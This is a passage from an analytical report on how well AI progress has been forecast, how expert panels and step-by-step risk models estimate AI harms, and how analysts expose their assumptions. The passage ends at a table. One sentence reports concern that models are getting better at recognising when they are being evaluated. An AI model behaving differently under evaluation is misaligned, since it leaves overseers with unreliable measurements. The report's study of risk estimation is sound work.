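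The eighth wave asked respondents to predict the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts' median is now very unlikely to prove right, because the record would have to rise by no more than another 10% in almost eight months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that 50% horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and METR has found similar trends for both 50% and 80% horizons.

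Forecasts of the 50% horizon have done better. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. In March, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a figure of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If horizons keep doubling at the same rate, the year will end at about 35 hours, which is within Cotra's January range, so her original forecast looks considerably more accurate than she judged it to be.

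Her March reading was also very uncertain, as she acknowledged. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake, since corrected, that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. Nguyen and Fithian compared methods using proper scoring rules and found that a method that lets difficulty rise unevenly with task length predicted models' results better than METR's, which assumes a steady rise.

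*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum user's reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. Forecasts of how fast horizons will double are therefore easier to score fairly than forecasts of their length in hours.

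Some expectations for this measure were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than in earlier years, but without a very large jump.

### Tests, work and society

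A correct forecast of a test score can still mislead someone who wants to know what AI will do in an office. METR's tasks require no familiarity with a particular workplace, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new recruit, rather than an experienced employee, could do in two hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use by their own staff. At an 80% success rate, he found, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were above 100. The comparison shows that anyone who reads 27 hours as "three days of an employee's work" is probably far too optimistic, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the company data covers different kinds of task.

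*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also reports that Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. But models' judgement is improving too. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests of AI, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

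Forecasts of AI's effects on GDP and employment have been much more accurate than forecasts of its progress in mathematics. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on either GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. This is only weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that effects arrive slowly, because many people who expect rapid AI progress made the same forecast. It is also consistent with the surge in AI revenue. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, already more than the $90 billion superforecasters had expected by December, but that is about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad.

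Forecasters have tended to expect more political change from AI than has occurred. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sorts the predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* into hits and misses. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, and AI persuasion strong enough to change people's political views. He now says that the propaganda fell short of what he had feared and that he was probably wrong about persuasion. *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The AI Digest's participants overestimated by more than a factor of three how many Americans would name technology as the country's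 main problem.

Nardo thinks capabilities are easier to forecast than political change because they follow smooth trends. Epoch AI adds that forecasters have much less data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. Both explanations are plausible, and they matter for policy because most harms depend on how people respond. An analyst's correct forecast of AI scores on hacking tests is little evidence that the analyst can predict whether hospitals will install security patches in time.

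### From next year to 2100

The tournament did not help officials who want to adopt the catastrophe estimates of the people with the best records. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

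There are reasons to trust good short-run forecasters anyway. Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a large forecasting tournament, and Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that they stayed accurate over several years, which luck would not explain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* adds that they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. Habits such as starting from a base rate or changing one's mind in small steps should help with forecasts over any time span. The lack of a correlation between skill and views on risk is also weak evidence against them. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and the most and least accurate groups differed so little that a real link could easily have been missed.

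However, the institute acknowledges limited evidence that superforecasters' advantage on short-range political and economic questions extends to technical subjects. Superforecasters then did worse than the experts on AI. Forecasters learn to correct their mistakes from quick feedback, which they can't get on questions about 2100. Habits that work over months may also fail over decades. For example, assuming that little will change works very well for the next quarter but poorly for a century that might bring as much change as the last one.

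Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, and people who worry about catastrophe sometimes argue that they must therefore have underestimated its danger too. How much to raise their estimate of the danger depends on why it was low. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that Bostrom would affirm general AI by 2100, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. If extinction requires general AI, then being certain that it would arrive, with nothing else changed, would have raised their estimate to 0.38 ÷ 0.748, or about 0.51%, still well below the AI experts' 3%. Most of the gap must then come from what they think general AI would do once it existed, and scores on mathematics tests are not direct evidence about that. A faster arrival might itself increase the danger by leaving less time to prepare, but that claim needs separate evidence.

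AI systems may eventually help researchers measure how well forecasting skill extends to unusual and long-range questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that researchers need to learn how their accuracy declines on less ordinary ones, such as what would follow if a certain party won an election. Because AI systems can answer thousands of questions, researchers could trace that decline in far more detail than they could with 169 people, though they would still have to wait to find out whether long-range forecasts were right.

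The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that general AI exists, and the five AI specialists who answered gave 9%. If he does, the Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, which are very poor for both groups. If he doesn't, they will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, and the superforecasters' lead will be too small to mean much. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead view long-term risk differently from everyone else.

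## How can expert judgement be turned into risk estimates that others can check?

An official who needs a risk estimate this year cannot wait until 2030 or 2100 to learn whose forecasts were right, but can ask for an estimate whose basis others can examine. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements, records who answered, what they were asked and how much their answers differed. A risk model divides the route from a hazard to a harm into steps and attaches an estimate to each, so critics can dispute a single step instead of the whole model. Analysts often combine the two, using expert elicitation to supply the estimates for the steps.

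### Questioning a panel

Suppose a health ministry wants to know the chance that a cyberattack will close a major hospital for at least a week next year. The first step is to choose a panel of experts. Hospital IT managers know how old their software is, and AI researchers know what next year's models may be able to do, but few people know both. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop whose 22 participants thought meaningful estimates required both kinds of knowledge.

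The organiser then defines the event. For example, the panel has to know whether a hospital that turns away ambulances but keeps its wards open counts as closed.

Next, each expert answers in private, because a junior analyst who has just heard a famous professor say 30% may hesitate to say 3%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) asks each expert for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Naming the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence.

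The organiser shows the panel everyone's answers and reasons, usually without names. An expert who gave 2% because hospitals keep backups may learn from a colleague that many hospitals have never tried to restore from them. Everyone then answers again in private, and the organiser combines the final answers. If three experts end at 40%, 10% and 4%, their mean is 18% and their median is 10%, so the choice of average affects the estimate the minister receives.

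This is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War. Murray and his colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, use a variant in which the experts discuss their first answers with one another. Answers usually converge between rounds. The experts may have learned something, or they may only dislike standing out, so close agreement in the final round is not evidence of accuracy.

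### How wording can create a finding

Misreporting what a survey asked can produce a result that the answers don't support. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, but it had asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality.

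An expert's forecast of a scenario's vote share can't be read as the probability that the scenario will happen. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will vote for the rapid scenario, because some colleagues are always enthusiastic, and see no chance of it winning. Another might see a 23% chance that rapid progress will be so obvious that everyone votes for it, and expect no votes for it otherwise. Both should forecast a 23% vote share. Asking the panel for the "closest match" causes a further problem, because a scenario can win the vote even if half of what it describes never happens.

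After readers pointed this out, the institute rewrote the finding as a predicted share of the panel. The experts' answers stayed the same, but an official who had read the first version would have thought that experts saw nearly a one-in-four chance of cancer-curing AI within about five years.

### Should every expert count equally?

Delphi studies usually give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For example, a cybersecurity panel might estimate how many hospitals reported ransomware attacks last quarter, just before the figure is published.

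In a simplified version of Cooke's method, experts answer each test question with a range they think is 90% likely to contain the answer. The organiser then calculates a calibration score and an information score for each expert. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss as badly as this one by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, which stops experts from doing well by giving extremely wide ones. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff, here 0.05, gets no weight.

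Here are three invented experts who answered the question about the hospital and ten test questions:

| | Dana | Ivo | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hospital closes | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Test answers that fell inside the range | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Calibration score | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Information score | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Product of the scores | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
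| Equal weight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Performance weight | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With equal weights, the panel's estimate is 18%. Performance weighting lowers it to 8%, because Dana's ranges were narrow and often wrong. Performance weighting can also raise an estimate. If Dana and Ruth had swapped test results, the performance-weighted estimate would have been 20%.

However, ten questions are so few that one more miss would have cut Ruth's weight from a third to about a tenth. Colson and Cooke reported in 2017 that performance weights beat equal weights in most of the 33 studies they re-examined, when they scored each combination on test questions held back from the weighting. Cooke has an obvious stake in that result, but the procedure is fair.

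The harder problem is finding test questions that resemble the real one. Good questions exist for hospital ransomware, but nobody knows which questions would identify the better judges of human extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link in its tournament between accuracy on short-run questions and estimates of long-run risk. Applying Cooke's method to extinction risk would therefore produce precise weights with little reason to trust them. SaferAI gives its experts equal weight.

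### Twenty-four risks and 272 experts

The MIT study mentioned at the start of this report, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of potential raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

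For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once for a world in which organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once for a world in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. The five risks with the highest average severity came out as follows:

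| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | 95% interval for that mean | Mean chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

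Eighteen of the 24 risks had a mean estimate of at least 10% if nothing changes, and none had a mean estimate below 5% even with pragmatic efforts. An official could easily read too much into these startling numbers.

The narrow intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's mean, not how much the experts disagreed. About 120 panellists claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If all of them rated that risk, a rough calculation from the published interval gives a standard deviation of more than 25 percentage points, which is larger than the mean of 21.5%. Many answers must therefore lie far below the mean and a minority far above it. A panel in which 80 people said 5% and 40 people said 54.5% would have the same mean and a similar spread, though nobody on it thought the chance was near 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts diverged sharply over how likely the worst outcomes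 were.

The definition of catastrophe matters just as much. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that cybercrime already does damage estimated in the hundreds of billions of dollars. AI could therefore pass the $100 billion mark by adding to ordinary fraud and extortion, without any single disaster. One panellist asked whether to rate all harm involving AI or only the harm that would not have happened without it, and these could differ enormously. The scale also has no category for a loss of $50 billion, which is too big for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

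Readers also cannot combine the individual estimates into an overall risk. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if the catastrophes always occurred together. The experts gave no joint estimate for the risks. The categories also overlap, because an AI that helped someone build a weapon would belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

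Specialists who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may well be more worried than those who don't. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. The researchers write that their panel's judgements agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but by that standard an estimate of 20% agrees with any forecast from 2% to 100%.

MIT Sloan's summary of the study describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". Saeri and colleagues draw a similar comparison, citing guidelines for dams among others. But they describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. A dam engineer can check an estimate against the record of dams that failed. Until the panel's percentages have been tested in a similar way, comparing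 them with an engineering threshold makes them seem more reliable than they have been shown to be.

The study is better evidence of what these specialists worry about. They regarded none of the 24 risks as negligible and expected ordinary precautions to help with all of them, though each may have pictured different precautions. The order of the top five risks means little, because their average severity scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so a sceptic can recalculate the results using medians or without the most alarmed respondents.

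### Breaking a risk into steps

A panellist who estimates a 20% chance of disaster may be thinking of a route to it that another panellist has never considered. A risk model sets out such routes in writing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as scenario building, which maps how a hazard leads to a harm, combined with risk estimation, which quantifies the likelihood and severity. Nuclear engineers used this approach in the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, dividing a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimating the probability of each and combining the estimates.

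In an invented example, a criminal gang must succeed at four steps to extort money from a hospital. The probability of success at each step assumes that the gang has completed the steps before it.

| Step | Best guess | Each a fifth higher | Each a fifth lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gang gets into the network | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Nobody notices in time | 40% | 48% | 32% |
| The gang locks the main systems | 50% | 60% | 40% |
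| The hospital cannot restore them from backups | 20% | 24% | 16% |
| All four | 2.0% | 4.1% | 0.8% |

If gangs make 100 attempts a year and each success costs $10 million, the expected loss is $20 million. An analyst who is slightly more pessimistic about every step gets $41 million, and one who is slightly more optimistic gets $8 million. The pessimist's estimate is 1.5 times the optimist's at each step, but five times as large in total. With twelve steps, the same disagreement at each step would make the totals differ by a factor of 130.

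A simulation replaces each single guess with a range. A computer draws a value from the range for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to show how often each total comes up. Suppose every guess in the example could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the total will probably lie between about 0.9% and 4.5%. If the same person is too pessimistic or too optimistic about every step, the errors don't cancel, and the total could be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. SaferAI therefore draws all the values in each run from one expert, instead of mixing one expert's optimism with another's pessimism.

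Sensitivity analysis shows which guess is worth improving. The analyst varies one step's probability across its plausible range and holds the others fixed. If the first step could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the total stays between 1.8% and 2.2%. If the last step could be anywhere from 5% to 60%, because nobody knows how many hospitals have usable backups, the total runs from 0.5% to 6%. The ministry would then learn more from testing backups at a few dozen hospitals than from another study of how gangs break in.

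Multiplying the experts' estimates can give the wrong overall probability if they judge each step separately, because the steps may depend on something they share. Suppose half the gangs are skilled and succeed at the four steps 90%, 70%, 90% and 38% of the time, while the rest are amateurs who succeed 10%, 10%, 10% and 2% of the time. The averages match the best guesses in the table. But skilled gangs complete all four steps 21.5% of the time and amateurs almost never do, so the overall success rate is 10.8%, over five times the 2% that comes from multiplying the averages. A gang that has passed the first step is probably skilled, and the separate estimates don't account for this. AI creates the same kind of link, since a model that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it. Dependence can also lower the overall probability, for instance if the quickest ways into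 a network are the ones that set off alarms.

Leaving out a route also distorts the result. If gangs could also reach the hospital through a supplier, and that route had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one route succeeds would be 4.9%. A model without the supplier would omit more than half the risk, even if its builders had estimated the four steps carefully.

### What the first AI risk models have produced

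The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but does not define them. SaferAI has made one of the most detailed attempts so far to define such methods. It starts from a set of attack scenarios and estimates the harm from each without AI. It then asks experts how the harm would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a given level of difficulty.

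Murray and colleagues built nine such models for cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the chance of success and the damage per success. In seven of the nine, estimated harm was higher with the AI of 2025 than without AI. No single factor explained the increase, and neither amateurs nor experts consistently benefited more from AI.

Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, but it covered only one of the nine scenarios modelled, because a single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers gave a language model the profiles of several invented specialists and had it answer in their place. Its probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but it was often more conservative about quantities such as the number of attackers, gave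 a lower total risk, and was more certain of its answers. Using an AI system to estimate the danger of AI systems is also circular, a problem that Jackson and colleagues expect to get worse as models become better at recognising evaluations.

To test its human review process, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it is a single test of one reviewer. It shows that an expert can spot planted errors, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

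The tests behind the estimates are also becoming outdated. SaferAI wants tests on which the best models still score well below the maximum, but by the end of 2025 the top score on Cybench, one of the two tests it used, was 82%. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present. They have a good reason to publish numbers that may be wrong, which is to let other experts find the particular estimate they disagree with.

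Jackson and colleagues reviewed the wider field in September 2026 and found no agreed method. They trace current work to five research traditions, each of which solves part of the problem:

| Tradition | What it offers | Why it is not enough for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Ways to divide an accident into smaller failures | Engineers must be able to list the failures in advance |
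| Catastrophic AI risk analysis | Accounts of harms without precedent | Few of them come with probabilities |
| Cybersecurity risk quantification | Estimates of attack frequency, vulnerability and loss | Its models assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly |
| Bayesian networks and causal inference | A way to represent how one factor affects another | Experts must supply many probabilities that they hardly know |
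| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Limits like those in weapons treaties | Terms such as "meaningful uplift" have no number attached |

They compare two leading proposals. SaferAI's follows particular attacks from start to finish. The other, from a group that includes Jackson and Raman, estimates whether the overall threat has reached the level at which a government should act. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. An analyst could add "skill of the gang" to the hospital example, connect it to all four steps, and get 10.8% instead of 2%. But the tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also cannot represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. Developers of both proposals helped write the paper, so the comparison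 is well informed but not independent.

Jackson and colleagues write that most current models treat their estimates as independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten estimates has 45 pairs that might be related. SaferAI makes each step conditional on the earlier ones, but leaves out other links, such as the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it starts to work. It also sets the chance of unmodelled routes to zero for simplicity.

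Workshop participants concluded that many models may in effect give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the routes to harm. This is true only if the models do not overestimate the risk from the routes they cover. A model that omits half the routes but assumes that hospitals never improve their defences could still overstate the total risk.

Researchers cannot check a model of a catastrophe against past catastrophes of the same kind, but they can check parts of it. If a model assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing one step, a controlled trial can test that assumption. The workshop also favoured building several models with different structures. Two models' estimates of annual damage might differ by a factor of ten, but both might still predict that better backups would prevent more damage than staff training, and the minister may need only that comparison.

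### Forecasts with and without safeguards

In its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the final risk under different conditions, rather than estimate each step. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match leading specialists on a demanding test of laboratory knowledge, and fell back to 0.4% if governments also required suppliers to screen orders for synthetic genetic material and developers kept strong safeguards on their models.

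This form of answer is convenient for policymakers because it estimates how much a decision would change the risk. By the specialists' estimates, the safeguards would remove more than nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. The condition is also easy to check. Most of the specialists had not expected AI to meet it before 2030, but testing for the study indicated that a model released in spring 2025 already had.

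The forecasts of the epidemic itself are much harder to check. A decade without one would be 86% likely if the annual risk were 1.5% and 96% likely if it were 0.4%, so such a decade would hardly help anyone tell which estimate was right. Forecasting the risk if a law exists also differs slightly from forecasting the law's effect on the risk. Someone who imagines a world with mandatory screening may also imagine a competent government with good hospitals, and lower their estimate partly for that reason.

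### Where worldview still enters

None of these methods can determine which scenarios an analyst should model. SaferAI's researchers chose nine from 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, with the help of four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, arguing that entirely new kinds would probably be a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That choice would seem natural to someone who sees AI as a normal technology, but someone who fears AI agents that attack on their own initiative would object that the models leave out the main danger, even if the calculations are correct.

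The choice of experts can matter even more. Judging by the 2022 tournament, selecting people for their knowledge of AI rather than their forecasting record may produce an estimate of extinction risk about eight times as high. The pool of specialists in AI risk is also small. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* shares four of its eleven authors with the 24-risk study, and many of that study's authors served on its panel, so an official who reads both is hearing partly from the same people.

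An analyst's worldview has the most influence on the steps that nobody has measured. Tests can show which hacking problems an AI model solves, but not how many people will turn to crime because it has become easier, or how soon a hospital will replace its old software. SaferAI's experts disagreed far more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the size of the damage than about the chance of success at each step. An analyst who trusts institutions to adapt will enter lower figures for the unmeasured steps than one who doesn't, and the risk model multiplies these estimates by the measured figures as if both were equally well founded.

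## Which practices expose an analyst's assumptions and interests, and do they work?

A risk model shows that an analyst gave hospitals a 20% chance of failing to restore their systems from backups, but not why the analyst chose 20% or what evidence would have raised it to 40%. Several other practices are meant to reveal that reasoning. They come mostly from intelligence agencies, climate science and medicine, as do nearly all the tests of whether they work.

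Success is hard to define. Riehle, in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, finds three criteria imperfect: whether a report met professional standards, whether it proved accurate, and whether it influenced a decision. A government reading AI assessments also needs to find and check the premise that a conclusion depends on. A practice can help with that without making the analyst more accurate, but most experiments have measured only accuracy.

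Suppose an adviser tells a health minister that AI-driven attacks on hospitals are under control. The minister has no way to check this.

### Listing the assumptions

In a key assumptions check, the analyst writes down what must be true for the conclusion to hold, what supports each assumption, and what observation would overturn it. For example, an analyst might assume that hospitals install urgent software fixes within days. Writing this down lets an official check it against hospital records.

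*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a CIA assessment built on a check of assumptions. The assessment's writers identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each one, they gave the evidence for and against it, the gaps in what they knew and the consequences if it was wrong. They also asked whether each assumption had once been true but no longer was. That question is useful for AI, where a statement about what models cannot do may stop being true within a year. An appendix recorded dissenting views and how heavily the conclusion depended on each assumption.

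Of 29 long CIA papers from two weeks in July 2014, 23 showed no sign of a structured analytic technique. Those 23 tended to predict that current trends would continue, without stating or questioning the assumptions behind that view. The papers that used these techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, though that may be because better analysts were more willing to use them. Artner and his colleagues at RAND found little or no evidence on whether particular techniques correct the biases they target. Some academic studies found that a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group's view, made people more confident in what they already believed.

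A list of assumptions can also become a formality. Many papers from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole US intelligence community, opened with key assumptions but offered no alternatives to them. A list is less likely to become a formality if the analyst names an observation that would overturn each assumption. *ICD 203*, the directive that sets standards for American intelligence analysis, similarly calls for indicators that would change how uncertain a judgement is. Assumptions must be specific enough to test, such as "four in five hospitals install urgent repairs within 14 days" rather than "hospitals will cope". For some premises about advanced AI, the decisive observation might come too late to be useful, in which case the analyst should say so.

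### Stating confidence and likelihood

*ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. An adviser could put the chance of a serious attack at 30% after studying ten years of records, or because there were no records and 30% felt about right. The likelihood is the same in both cases, but one good new study should change the second estimate much more than the first. If the adviser gives reasons for the confidence level, a reader can check whether the sources justify it.

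The words used to express confidence need definitions, however. The National Intelligence University found that the directive's 2007 version required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the levels. Analysts and agencies then used the levels inconsistently and disagreed about how confidence related to likelihood.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, asks its authors to grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five confidence levels. Grading them separately helps for AI too, because a small group of specialists can agree closely about something for which they have little evidence.

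The IPCC and US intelligence agencies also assign numbers to standard likelihood terms, but not the same numbers:

| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even, or about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

Without such a scale, readers assign their own odds to expressions of probability. The CIA recorded the odds that analysts and policy officials attached to common expressions. For "probably", 90% of analysts gave answers within ten points of the most frequent one, but for "possibly" only 53% did. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that people taking an online quiz split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable.

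Publishing a scale does not solve the problem if readers ignore it. When David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports, the readers took "very likely" to mean a probability much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numbers. Numbers also let others check forecasts for consistent errors. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites an earlier study in which analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious, and making the probabilities more extreme removed much of the error.

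Both scales are least useful for very small probabilities. The US scale stops at 1%, so it has no term for the sceptics' 0.1% estimate of existential catastrophe. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from zero to 1%, so a one-in-a-hundred danger and a one-in-a-million danger could get the same label. Analysts should therefore give a number for any rare event that would be disastrous.

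### How the International AI Safety Report treats disagreement

Bengio and colleagues involved people from opposing camps in their report. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group for the 2026 edition, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. So were Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and a later draft went to the senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. A claim that survived this process is probably one that neither camp could easily refute, so the report is a good guide to what they have in common.

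Where the evidence does not settle a question, the writers tend to set out a range of possibilities. The executive summary calls it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. It says that shortages of data or energy could slow progress and that AI speeding up AI research could accelerate it, but it gives no probability for any of the three outcomes. A minister with limited funds needs to know whether "plausible" means 5% or 60%.

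The writers are more precise about gaps in the evidence. They say that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. This lets readers separate what is known to happen from guesses about how often it happens.

The Safety Report's format doesn't show who disagrees with whom. A disclaimer says that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. The writers incorporated reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate, but they don't mention publishing those comments in their account of the process. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. An official reading the Safety Report therefore can't see where Kapoor would disagree with Russell, or what changes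 the listed reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, asked for.

The 2026 edition also narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The writers explain this choice and say they mean to complement broader assessments. But someone who read only this report could mistake its scope for a ranking of which risks matter most.

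### Comparing rival hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with rival hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then scores how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. The analyst counts only the negative scores and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. A reader can see which hypotheses the analyst considered and challenge any score.

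Mandel and colleagues illustrate a flaw in the scoring rule, which can pick a hypothesis that almost nothing supports. If five items score +2, +2, +2, +2 and −2 for one hypothesis and 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1 for another, the second wins.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day's training and instructions to use it. All 50 then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captive belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the right answer, and the task's published figures also show what happens to someone who ignores the population shares:

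| Tribe | Share of population | Probability if shares are ignored | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

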